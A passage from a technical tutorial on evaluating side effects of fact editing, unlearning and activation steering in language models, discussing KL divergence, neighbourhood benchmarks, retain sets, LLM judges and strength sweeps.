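A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the program picks one, and the model repeats the process with that token added. Interventions on these models change a stored fact, remove a body of knowledge or steer a behaviour such as concision. All three can cause collateral damage that LPIPS and DINO can't measure.

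A tester can compare the probabilities that the original and changed models give to possible next tokens, before either model picks one. Comparing finished texts is less reliable because once the models pick different tokens, each continues from its own text, so a trivial early difference can lead to two quite different answers.

### Compare the next-token probabilities

The tester gives both models the same unrelated prompt and records the probability of every possible next token. The KL divergence from the original model's distribution $p$ to the changed model's distribution $q$ then measures how far the prediction has moved. Suppose only three tokens are possible, and their probabilities change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

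$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.108 - 0.081 + 0 = 0.027$$

The result is 0.027 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The first token is still the most likely, so a program that always picks the top token would make the same choice. But a program that samples would now pick the second token 30% of the time instead of 20%.

Top-token agreement is the share of prompts on which both models have the same most likely token. It is easier to interpret than KL divergence, but it misses changes like the one above and can exaggerate small ones. If the probabilities move from 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 to 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30, the top token changes even though the KL divergence is only 0.001.

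Neither measure depends on a random seed, because both use the model's probabilities before sampling. Running the original model twice should therefore give zero divergence, apart from rounding error. To compare the models beyond the first token of an answer, the tester can feed both the same passage and average the divergence over every position in it.

Task accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Of the three measures, it is the closest to what users care about, but it can stay the same when gains and losses cancel out. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before an intervention, then loses eight of those and gains eight others, its accuracy is still 80% although 16 results have changed. Counting gains and losses separately reveals these changes.

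*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses all three kinds of evidence to test edits that stop a model from reciting memorised text. The first test uses other contexts that need the same tokens. For example, if an edit stops a model from completing a memorised address with "Street", the model should still write "Street" in other addresses. The second test measures KL divergence on random contexts, and the third measures the likelihood of ordinary text and performance on general benchmarks. The paper also applies 100 edits in a row without restoring the weights and repeats some of the tests during the sequence, because damage too small to notice after one edit may add up.

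### Edited facts and their neighbours

A fact edit should change one association, such as where the Louvre is, and leave other facts unchanged. An early benchmark, zsRE, checked this with one unrelated fact per edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) found that this test hardly detects damage, because it draws its questions from an enormous range of facts, while an edit is most likely to damage facts about subjects related to the edited one.

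They built CounterFact to test those related subjects. Each of its 21,919 records asks for a false edit, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and comes with about ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the original answer. For the Louvre, these could ask where other Paris landmarks are. If $o^c$ is the correct answer and $o^*$ the false one, then

$$\text{neighbourhood score} = \text{share of prompts with } P(o^c) > P(o^*)$$

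GPT-2 XL, a small language model from 2019, scores 78.1% on neighbourhood prompts before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the false fact. On the zsRE test, the same kind of fine-tuning lowers accuracy on unrelated facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%. The neighbourhood prompts are near controls and, as in image models, they reveal more of the damage than unrelated controls do.

ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, changes one weight matrix in one layer. It scores 75.4% on the neighbourhood prompts and makes the false answer more likely than the true one in essentially every case, which suggests that it is both effective and specific. Its effect on the style of the text was harder to detect, because an automatic measure of repetition gave almost the same score to ROME and to a constrained form of fine-tuning, although 15 volunteers who read samples found ROME's text somewhat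 less fluent.

### Mention the edited fact first

A year later, *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson et al., 2023) showed that a small change to the prompts could make these edits fail. Its benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited fact in front of each neighbourhood prompt. After an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right continuation is still "French".

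These are the neighbourhood scores for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers:

| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The unedited model also loses 0.20, so that part of the drop comes from the prompt, probably because language models tend to repeat a word they have just read. The model edited with ROME loses 0.26 more than the unedited model, and the one edited with MEMIT loses 0.22 more. These extra losses are evidence of a side effect that the original benchmark missed. After ROME, the model prefers the false answer for two thirds of the neighbourhood prompts.

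The ranking also reverses, with MEMIT scoring best on CounterFact and constrained fine-tuning scoring best on CounterFact+. This doesn't make fine-tuning better overall, because in tests by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, it carried the new fact over to only 47.9% of reworded prompts, compared with 99.1% for ROME. An edit that works only for one wording is less likely to affect other outputs.

The neighbourhood score also compares only two answers. In one example, an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome also made "Vatican" more likely, but comparing "Paris" with "Rome" would not reveal this. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. For MEMIT on GPT-J, this divergence rises about tenfold when the prompt mentions the edited fact.

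### A stable neighbourhood score can hide large changes

The original score remains in use. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still describes it as the standard protocol for CounterFact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested how well it detects damage. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits at once in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and varied $\lambda$, which sets how strongly the method penalises changes to other knowledge. A lower $\lambda$ means weaker protection:

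| $\lambda$ | Neighbourhood score (%) | KL divergence | Same top token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 |

As protection weakens from the strongest setting to the weakest, the neighbourhood score falls by only 2.6 points, but the divergence grows more than thirtyfold and the top token changes on about a quarter of the prompts. The most strongly protected model scores slightly higher than the unedited one.

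Scoring exact answers, by contrast, is too strict. On 2,000 questions from zsRE, another language model judged that Llama's own answers agreed with the benchmark's in only 33% of cases. Even among those, the exact wording matched 0.5% of the time, since a model may write "MIT" where the benchmark expects "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

Some papers give partial credit by giving the model the correct answer up to each token and checking whether it predicts the next one. A model given "Massachusetts" can predict "Institute of Technology" even if it has no information about where anyone works. On the questions that Llama got wrong, it predicted 37.6% of the tokens in the correct answers when tested this way.

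Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the changed model with the original instead of with an answer key. Their evidence shows that KL divergence and top-token agreement detect changes that the older scores miss, but it doesn't show that those changes harm users. They checked the measures against $\lambda$, which directly penalises change inside the model, so any sensitive measure of change should vary with it. They also compared only the first token after each question. If the model used to begin "Mike works at" and now begins "He works at", its top token has changed, but the fact it states may not have. Reading a sample of the full answers would show how often that happens.

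The same KL divergence can correspond to very different rates of agreement. Agreement is 76.8% on CounterFact's questions at a divergence of about 0.43, but 56.0% on zsRE's at about 0.45. KL figures are also hard to compare between papers. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report about 0.00001 for MEMIT on CounterFact+, tens of thousands of times lower than the figures above. They made one edit at a time, which may explain some of the gap. Their code may also have averaged over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of summing over them, as the formula requires. A tester should publish any KL result with the value from rerunning the unedited model and a small worked example of the calculation.

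High agreement can also mean that an edit failed. In the same study, an editor called WISE keeps the top token on 97.7% of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, compared with 76.8% for MEMIT. But only 18.0% of WISE's edits succeed, while 97.4% of MEMIT's do.

### Retain sets and general benchmarks

Removing knowledge from a language model is usually called unlearning. Unlearning papers call the erase set the "forget set" and the preserve set the "retain set". Either term can refer to the text used for training or the questions used for testing, so a paper needs to specify which.

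Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, appear especially often. TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model first learns all of them and must then forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors while remembering the rest. WMDP has expert multiple-choice questions on knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone build a weapon or launch an attack. It tests retention with MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) still uses MMLU accuracy to measure retention.

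An MMLU average, like an average over image captions, can hide a large loss in one area. RMU, the intervention published with WMDP, cuts accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the MMLU average falls only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But accuracy on MMLU's virology questions falls from 52.4% to 25.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that the benchmark doesn't make clear what the right result would be. Some of this loss may be intended if ordinary virology overlaps with the knowledge being removed. Anyone removing knowledge of bioweapons therefore has to decide in advance which virology questions the model should still answer for a medical student.

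### Questions that combine forgotten and retained knowledge

Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate questions. A method can do well on such a test if the model learns to tell the two kinds of question apart, refusing those that test forgetting and answering those that test retention. The same model can fail when a user asks about both.

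One test used prompts that joined two TOFU questions, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. A model trained without the forgotten authors made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly, which is the behaviour that unlearning should reproduce. In the published example, a model trained with preference optimisation to prefer refusals refused the whole prompt. ECO uses a classifier to decide whether to scramble a prompt. It classified the pair as harmless, so the model answered both questions, including the one about the author it should have forgotten.

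In the full test, under both methods, the model answered retained questions well when they were asked alone and much worse when each was paired with a forgotten one. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely, scored lower on retained questions asked alone, but its score hardly changed when they were paired. This suggests that the longer prompt alone didn't cause the other methods' losses. It also means that asking the questions separately can make the less robust method look better.

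In a second test, Thaker and colleagues replaced one incorrect option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the text used for unlearning on WMDP. They excluded questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been right. The unmodified model generally did slightly better than before, but the accuracy of the RMU model fell by about 28 percentage points, to near chance. A single term associated with the target was enough to disrupt answers to questions about other subjects, much as mentioning an edited fact disrupts answers about neighbouring facts.

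A benchmark's structure can also make forgetting and retention too easy to achieve. In TOFU, nearly every question or answer contains the author's full name. A filter that searches for the forgotten names and withholds any matching reply scores at least 99.7% on forgetting and 100% on retention, without changing the model. But if a prompt paired a question the model should forget with one it should still answer, the filter would withhold both answers.

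*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) turns these tests into a benchmark for four existing datasets. It includes 400 paired questions for TOFU and 200 that join a question about Harry Potter to one about another fictional series. It also extends the test of wrong answers by swapping in many different terms from the forgotten material, sometimes several per question. Existing methods do much worse on BLUR than on the original benchmarks, and simple methods do better on average than more recent ones.

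BLUR's paired questions test whether a model can separate two topics in one prompt, but not whether it keeps its knowledge of topics close to the target. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose retained questions unrelated to the target, partly because they could not be sure that related knowledge should survive. The pairs also don't cover single questions that belong to both the target and the retained knowledge. Hu and colleagues give the example of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines, a medical question about a toxin that could also serve as a weapon. A tester needs near controls and a few mixed questions like this one as well as the pairs.

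*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, repeats the warning that testing forgotten and retained content on separate sets of questions gives too favourable a picture. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that combine the two and scores each part against its own answer. The paper's method, EASE, leaks 22.2% less forgotten content on these questions than an earlier method, ULD.

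They also show why blocking an answer everywhere can be wrong. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a model trained only on the retained data would give to a set of answers, and suppose an intervention forces their probability down to at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below $\rho$, then

$$\text{distance from the retrained model} \ge \rho - \alpha$$

The distance between the two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of answers. The blocked answers are one such set, so the distance is at least $\rho - \alpha$. For example, a retrained model might guess "London" 30% of the time when asked where a forgotten British author was born, because many authors were born there. If an intervention lowers the probability of "London" below 5%, the resulting model must differ from the retrained model by at least 25 percentage points.

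As with image models, it is important to test on questions that were not used in training. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) studies models that process both images and text. It splits both the forget set and the retain set into training and test parts, and notes that earlier work often trained on the whole sets.

### Side effects of steering across 67 behaviours

Facts and exam questions have answers, but steering usually targets a manner of responding, such as being brief or careful. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, made the broadest study of what else such steering changes. They measured 67 behaviours, from empathy to minimal code changes, in three openly available models:

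1. They computed a steering direction for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts.
2. They found the widest range of strengths, from pushing against the behaviour to pushing towards it, at which the text stayed fluent and not too repetitive.
3. They generated four responses at each of five strengths for 96 prompts. With 67 behaviours, that makes about 128,000 responses per model.
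4. A language model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the ratings as the strength increased.

If $w_i$ is the width of the range for the steered behaviour $i$ and $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ is the slope of the line for behaviour $j$ on prompt $p$, the side effect is

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i \operatorname*{mean}_p \hat\beta_{ijp}$$

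The side effect is the difference in the rating between the strongest push towards the steered behaviour and the strongest push against it. When the side effect is 0.25, the rating at either end differs from the unsteered model's by about half that.

Steering had to change its own behaviour reliably before Ong and colleagues counted its side effects. They also corrected for the thousands of statistical tests involved. The results were:

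| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that steering reliably changed | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Tested pairs with a significant side effect (%) | 33 | 49 | 50 |
| Median size of those effects | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Size exceeded by the largest tenth | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Pairs that affect each other in opposite directions | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Variation explained by the best cosine measure (%) | 21.5 | 23.2 | 19.4 |

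On average, steering one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine. The largest effect on that model was a rise of 1.09 in initiative, from steering meant to make it explain its policies more clearly.

Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests that the side effects come from the particular directions rather than from disturbing the model in general. But the control covered only six combinations with one seed, which is weak evidence for a study of this size.

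Side effects are often asymmetric. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Repeating the analysis on random halves of the prompts reproduced the signs in at least 95% of these pairs.

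A small cosine between two steering directions is therefore not reliable evidence that they interfere little, though it is commonly treated that way. The cosine between A and B equals the cosine between B and A, so it can't predict when steering with A affects B in the opposite direction from how steering with B affects A. The best version of the measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and which version was best differed between models. Similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict how much steering would change refusals, so a low value is not evidence that steering is safe.

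A single axis, running from elaborate to terse responses, accounts for about 64% of the variation in all three models. Steering that makes a model elaborate tends to increase initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching together. Pairs of behaviours that rarely occur together in ordinary text were no more common among the side effects than among all pairs, and response length explained at most 19% of the variation. These results suggest that the links are not simply true by definition, although a minimal answer does leave little room for examples. About half of the individual side effects stayed largely the same without the main axis.

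### Choose which other behaviours to test

Few testers can generate 128,000 responses, so most have to choose which behaviours to test. On Gemma-3-4B, where steering affects about 22 of the 66 other behaviours, someone who tests three at random has a 29% chance of missing every affected one. Testing ten lowers that chance to about 1%, but may still miss the largest effect.

Some behaviours change under almost any steering, which makes them especially worth checking for side effects. Which behaviour is measured explains 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while which behaviour is steered explains only 5% to 15%. In the published list of nine especially strong effects on Gemma-3-4B, six are changes in initiative or in the use of examples, so those two behaviours belong in most tests of steering, whatever the target.

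Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering the model. They trained a probe to recognise each behaviour in ordinary responses, and a linear map $W$ to predict how activations change between the steered layer and a later one. The predicted effect of steering direction $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is $\langle Wv_i, r_j\rangle$, where $r_j$ is the probe for that behaviour. For the 10% of direction and behaviour pairs with the largest predicted effects, the predicted sign was correct in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

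The forecast's accuracy is useful, but plain cosine similarity got 66% to 75% right on its own top tenth, and the difference between the two was not statistically clear for any model. The forecast ranked whole sets of side effects better than cosine similarity did in most tests, but a simple list of the behaviours that usually change most was better at finding the largest effects.

A reasonable test set therefore has four parts:

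- behaviours that change under most steering, such as initiative and the use of examples;
- behaviours whose loss would do serious harm, such as refusing dangerous requests, even if no forecast flags them;
- behaviours that a forecast does flag, if the tester can train the probes;
- a few chosen at random from the rest, to show how common other side effects are.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the list. A model has no occasion to show empathy when someone asks for prime numbers, so its responses to such prompts can't reveal a loss of empathy. Ong and colleagues used six kinds of prompt, including angry complaints, buggy code and borderline harmful requests. MMLU has a similar limitation, since multiple-choice answers provide almost no evidence about tone, caution or refusals.

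### Limits of language-model judges

A language model gives all these ratings, so their accuracy depends on its judgement. In this study, it assigns a probability to each possible rating, and the score is the average of the ratings weighted by those probabilities. If it gives 50% each to 2 and 3, the score is 2.5. This makes small shifts visible, but a move from 1.5 to 1.75 may matter more or less to a reader than one from 3.0 to 3.25.

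A second judge from a different company's model family agreed closely with the first on a subset of the responses, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But two language models can share the same mistakes, and agreement with a person was usually weaker. One of the researchers rated at least 20 responses for each of 15 important behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlations ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four of the 15 reached the team's pass mark of 0.70. A language model drafted the human ratings and the researcher then corrected them, which may have raised the agreement.

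The four that passed were detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and the use of analogies. Claims about the other 11 rest mainly on the agreement between the two judges. Ong and colleagues accept that their results show consistency under these judges and not absolute truth. The broad finding that side effects are common could hold despite a fair amount of error in individual ratings, but the same error could much more easily undermine a claim that steering changes one particular behaviour by 0.20.

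Judges also need separate questions about basic quality. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 rate the responses from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 on the intended trait, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting the same model to show it. But averaged over all 50 behaviours, relevance to the user's question was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. These averages probably include steering strengths at which the text became incoherent, whereas Ong and colleagues excluded such strengths before taking measurements.

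Bas and Novak also left out items that the judge refused to score or gave no clear number for. If steered text is harder to score, leaving out the worst responses makes the intervention look better than it is, so the number of missing scores should appear beside each average.

To check a judge before using it on a behaviour, a tester can ask two or more people to each rate about 20 responses from both models, without knowing which model wrote them or seeing any machine ratings. If their ranking disagrees with the judge's, the rubric needs rewriting or people need to do the rating.

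## Compare interventions across strengths and trade-offs

Nearly every intervention has a setting for its strength, such as $\eta$ in ESD, the coefficient $\beta$ in steering or the number of training steps. Most published comparisons use one setting per method. A weaker intervention usually does less damage, so a method with a weak default setting can look more selective than it is.

These invented results for two methods show the problem. Suppression is the drop in how often the target appears, and damage is the drop for near controls, both in percentage points:

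| Strength | A: suppression | A: damage | B: suppression | B: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 2 | 60 | 4 |
| Medium | 70 | 8 | 80 | 7 |
| High | 90 | 18 | 92 | 12 |
| Very high | 98 | 40 | 95 | 30 |

B does less damage than A at every level of suppression that both cover, though only A reaches 98 points. At 90 points of suppression, A does 18 points of damage, and B does about 11 if its damage rises evenly between its medium and high settings. But if A's default is medium and B's is high, a paper that tested only the defaults would report 8 points of damage for A and 12 for B, which would make A look better.

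One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. B's medium setting dominates A's, and so does its high setting. No setting dominates any of the other six, which form the Pareto frontier. The choice among them depends on how much damage the user will accept for more suppression.

### Sweep the strength

1. Choose strengths that run from no visible effect to obvious breakdown, and include zero.
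2. Run the same prompts and seeds at every strength, for the target, the near controls and the unrelated controls.
3. Plot suppression against damage, with one curve per method and a separate plot for each kind of control.
4. Compare damage at levels of suppression chosen in advance, or suppression at chosen levels of damage.
5. If one strength has to be picked for use, pick it on one set of prompts and report its results on another.

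A comparison has to cover a wide enough range of strengths to show how interventions differ. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compares plain steering with a corrected version at five strengths on a small Llama model. At low strength both are near chance, so a test there would find no difference. As strength grows, plain steering increases the target effect and the spillover onto other values roughly in proportion, while the corrected version increases only the target effect. The curves are rough because the test used only 20 questions for each of four values.

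A method with several settings needs a sweep over more than one of them. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) erases 100 celebrities at once. Its setting $\lambda_e$ mainly controls erasure, and $\lambda_0$ mainly protects general image quality:

| $\lambda_e$ | $\lambda_0$ | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Related concepts recognised (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 7.70 | 93.48 | 17.61 |
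| 900 | 50 | 3.44 | 94.42 | 18.33 |
| 900 | 80 | 5.67 | 93.85 | 17.55 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2.85 | 93.25 | 19.01 |
| 1,200 | 50 | 2.03 | 89.73 | 19.69 |

Raising $\lambda_e$ to 900 and $\lambda_0$ to 80 gives better results in all three columns than the row with $\lambda_e$ at 600, although the FID improvement is tiny. Varying only $\lambda_e$ would miss this, and would suggest that 600 gives the best FID and that better erasure reduces image quality. With $\lambda_0$ at 50, raising $\lambda_e$ from 900 to 1,200 removes another 1.4 points of the target but loses 4.7 points on related concepts.

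### Match methods before comparing them

A full curve takes many runs, so some researchers compare methods at a few matched points. *MANCE* (2026), which erases concepts from a model's representations, sets limits on how much accuracy a control concept may lose and compares each method's strongest erasure within each limit. Some methods can't meet a strict limit in every test. According to the paper, a good average over a few easy cases is weaker evidence than the same average over all cases.

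For weight edits, *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) adjusts the strength after training by mixing the old weights $\theta_0$ with the new weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The tester lowers $\alpha$ until the model performs well enough on the material it should keep, then compares forgetting. The paper finds that new methods claimed as improvements often don't lie on the frontier between removal and retention. *GRU* (2025) uses the same procedure to compare methods at 85%, 90% and 95% retention. Mixing takes little compute, but a mixed model may behave differently from one trained more gently from the start.

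Two methods with equal retention can still differ in other ways. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) examines why some unlearned models resist attempts to retrain the forgotten material. It compares checkpoints within bands of equal utility, and separately matches the number of pruned weights and the size of the weight change. One method has no checkpoint in some bands, which could mean that it can't reach those utility levels or that the sweep skipped over them.

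Steering studies often use the strongest setting that keeps the text coherent. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tests 15 strengths for each sparse-autoencoder feature and finds the highest one that leaves at most 10% of responses incoherent. This is fairer than using one strength for all features. However, the 40 features tested this way came from a first pass over 1,000 features at a single strength, which could have missed features that work best at a different strength.

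The quality cut-off can also change the results. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports each method's largest effect among the strengths at which its text scores above 85 out of 100 for both fluency and adherence to the prompt. On a test of emotions, raising the cut-off from 75 to 90 reduces the reported percentage increase by 91 and 94 points for two strong methods, by 64 points for the paper's own method, and by nothing for a weak method called SEA. SEA's text already met the stricter standard because the method changed so little. Reporting results at two or three cut-offs would show whether the ranking of methods depends on the cut-off.

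### Steering and prompting in SteerScope

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerScope, the broadest test suite for language-model steering. It covers 23 methods on the two- and nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. Nineteen methods act on activations, two are forms of prompting, and two are forms of fine-tuning. Most of the adjustable methods run at 14 strengths.

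The suite has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly a response expresses the target concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. The other three measure transfer to new languages and dependence on training data. If $x_j(\alpha)$ is the score on side-effect metric $j$ at strength $\alpha$, arranged so that higher is better, and $s_j$ is the width of its scale, then

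$$\text{composite side effect} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j(0)-x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

On both models, any activation-steering method that raises concept expression more than prompting also has a larger composite side effect. The prompting baseline puts a short instruction, written by another language model, before the user's request. A-PSR, one of the strongest steering methods, learns a direction for every layer and adjusts the steering strength for each token. It raises concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

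A side effect of 0.12 means an average loss of 12% of each metric's range. This average can hide a severe loss. A model that lost one metric completely and kept the other ten would score only 0.09. Improvements on some metrics can also cancel losses on others, and some methods do improve side-effect metrics at low strength. On the smaller model, some raise MMLU scores, and the gain disappears or becomes a loss when the direction is reversed.

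Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings to test whether the result depended on weighting the metrics equally. When all weightings were equally likely, in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger, no method dominated prompting. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figures were 88.6% and 92.1%. The result is therefore robust, except for users who care about only one or two side effects.

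The result also doesn't show that prompting is better in general. Prompting has only one setting, so it is a single point on the plot. It doesn't dominate A-PSR, which has a stronger effect with a larger trade-off, and someone who needs that stronger effect can't get it from this prompt. SteerScope measures adding a concept, so the ranking may not hold for suppressing one, especially when users try to bring the concept back.

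*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found a similar advantage for prompting on two Llama models. On the smaller one, coherence was 4.57 without intervention, 4.62 with a simple prompt and 2.24 with an automatic method for steering features. But the paper gives only one average per method, so it doesn't show how weaker steering would have performed.

SteerScope's shuffled-label control does not appear in a table of methods that improved a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by at least 0.1 on the smaller model. Ten of the 23 real methods don't appear either, including both that use sparse autoencoders.

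The trade-off also depends on the language of the prompts. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on English prompts, then used it on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. These are some of the results for the smaller model, on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
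| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| S-PSR | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Relevance here is how closely the response addresses the instruction. The loss of relevance was larger outside English for 11 of the 13 methods in the full table, though for one of them by only 0.001. HyperSteer expressed the concept just as strongly, but its loss of relevance doubled. The two exceptions, S-PSR and FLAS, also expressed the concept less, so they may have had a weaker effect in the other languages. A strength that looks safe in English therefore needs another check in each language where people will use the model.

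### A single score hides a choice of weights

Many papers combine suppression and preservation into one number to rank methods. Amara and colleagues use a harmonic mean of three percentages in EraseBench: how often the target is absent, how often its synonyms are absent, and how often the model still draws similar concepts. On similar objects, the sums for Receler and UCE are

$$\text{Receler} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{91.9}+\frac{1}{80.0}+\frac{1}{65.4}} = 77.6, \qquad \text{UCE} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{58.2}+\frac{1}{31.7}+\frac{1}{82.7}} = 49.3$$

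Receler scores 28 points higher than UCE, although UCE preserves more of the similar objects. The harmonic mean falls sharply when any component is low, so UCE's 31.7 for synonyms pulls its score down. This also helps expose extreme cases such as the unmodified model, which preserves everything but scores only 16.0. An ordinary average would give it 36.1.

Two of the three parts measure suppression, so preservation gets a third of the weight. Without the synonyms, the scores would be 76.4 for Receler and 68.3 for UCE, a lead of only 8 points. To vary the weights, let $w$ be the share given to preservation and split the rest equally between the target and its synonyms:

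$$H_w = \frac{1}{\frac{1-w}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}\right)+\frac{w}{c}}$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the three percentages in the order above. The two methods tie when $w$ is about 0.80. When $w$ is 0.90, UCE scores 75.1 and the other method scores 67.0. A provider with a legal duty to remove something would reasonably choose a low $w$, while a researcher who claims that a component affects only cats should put much more weight on preservation.

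The ranking also changes with the kind of target. For artists' styles, with the original equal weights, UCE scores 60.0 and Receler 41.0. Scores for objects and styles aren't directly comparable, because the original model draws only 85.0% of the similar objects and 69.0% of the similar styles correctly. An intervention that removed the target and all its synonyms and left everything else unchanged would score 94.4 for objects and 87.0 for styles.

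*To Erase, or Not to Erase* proposes BEUS, another single score for this trade-off. Any such score is easier to judge when the paper also reports the score's components and how much their weights can vary before the ranking changes.

### Overlap between concepts and a bound on damage

A frontier shows what existing methods achieve, but a better method might move it. Wang and colleagues argue that no method can pass a certain limit, because related concepts overlap inside the model.

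Take one layer and one denoising step, and average the cross-attention output over the picture. Each prompt then gives one activation. The region $R_c$ contains the activations of all prompts whose pictures show concept $c$, and $R_c^{(\rho)}$ is the same region widened by a distance $\rho$ in every direction. For a target $u$, the overlap coefficient is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{volume of the part of } R_u^{(\rho)} \text{ that other concepts' widened regions cover}}{\text{volume of } R_u^{(\rho)}}$$

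$\kappa$ ranges from 0, when no other concept overlaps the target's region, to 1, when other concepts cover all of it. Nobody can compute these volumes directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ from 50 prompts per concept. For "horse", they count the share of horse activations that lie as close to a neighbouring concept's activation as two typical horse activations lie to each other. The estimates are 0.27 for "castle", 0.77 for "cat", 0.81 for "horse", 0.82 for "bear" and 0.89 for "dog".

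Recall that $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which the target may still appear for any prompt, and $\gamma$ limits how far the activations for other prompts may move on average. The theorem states that

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

$L$ is the most that a concept's probability can change when the activation moves by one unit. Wang and colleagues estimate it at 0.174 from pairs of prompts. With $\kappa$ at 0.8 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, other prompts' activations would have to move by at least 4.4 on average. The proof goes as follows:

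1. A prompt that always produced the target must now produce it with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Its probability falls by at least $1-\varepsilon$, so its activation must move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. This step assumes that probability changes smoothly with the activation.
2. At least a share $\kappa$ of non-target prompts have activations in the overlap. This is a further assumption, which Wang and colleagues call mass-volume regularity.
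3. Activations in the overlap move at least as far as the target's do. The average movement is therefore at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

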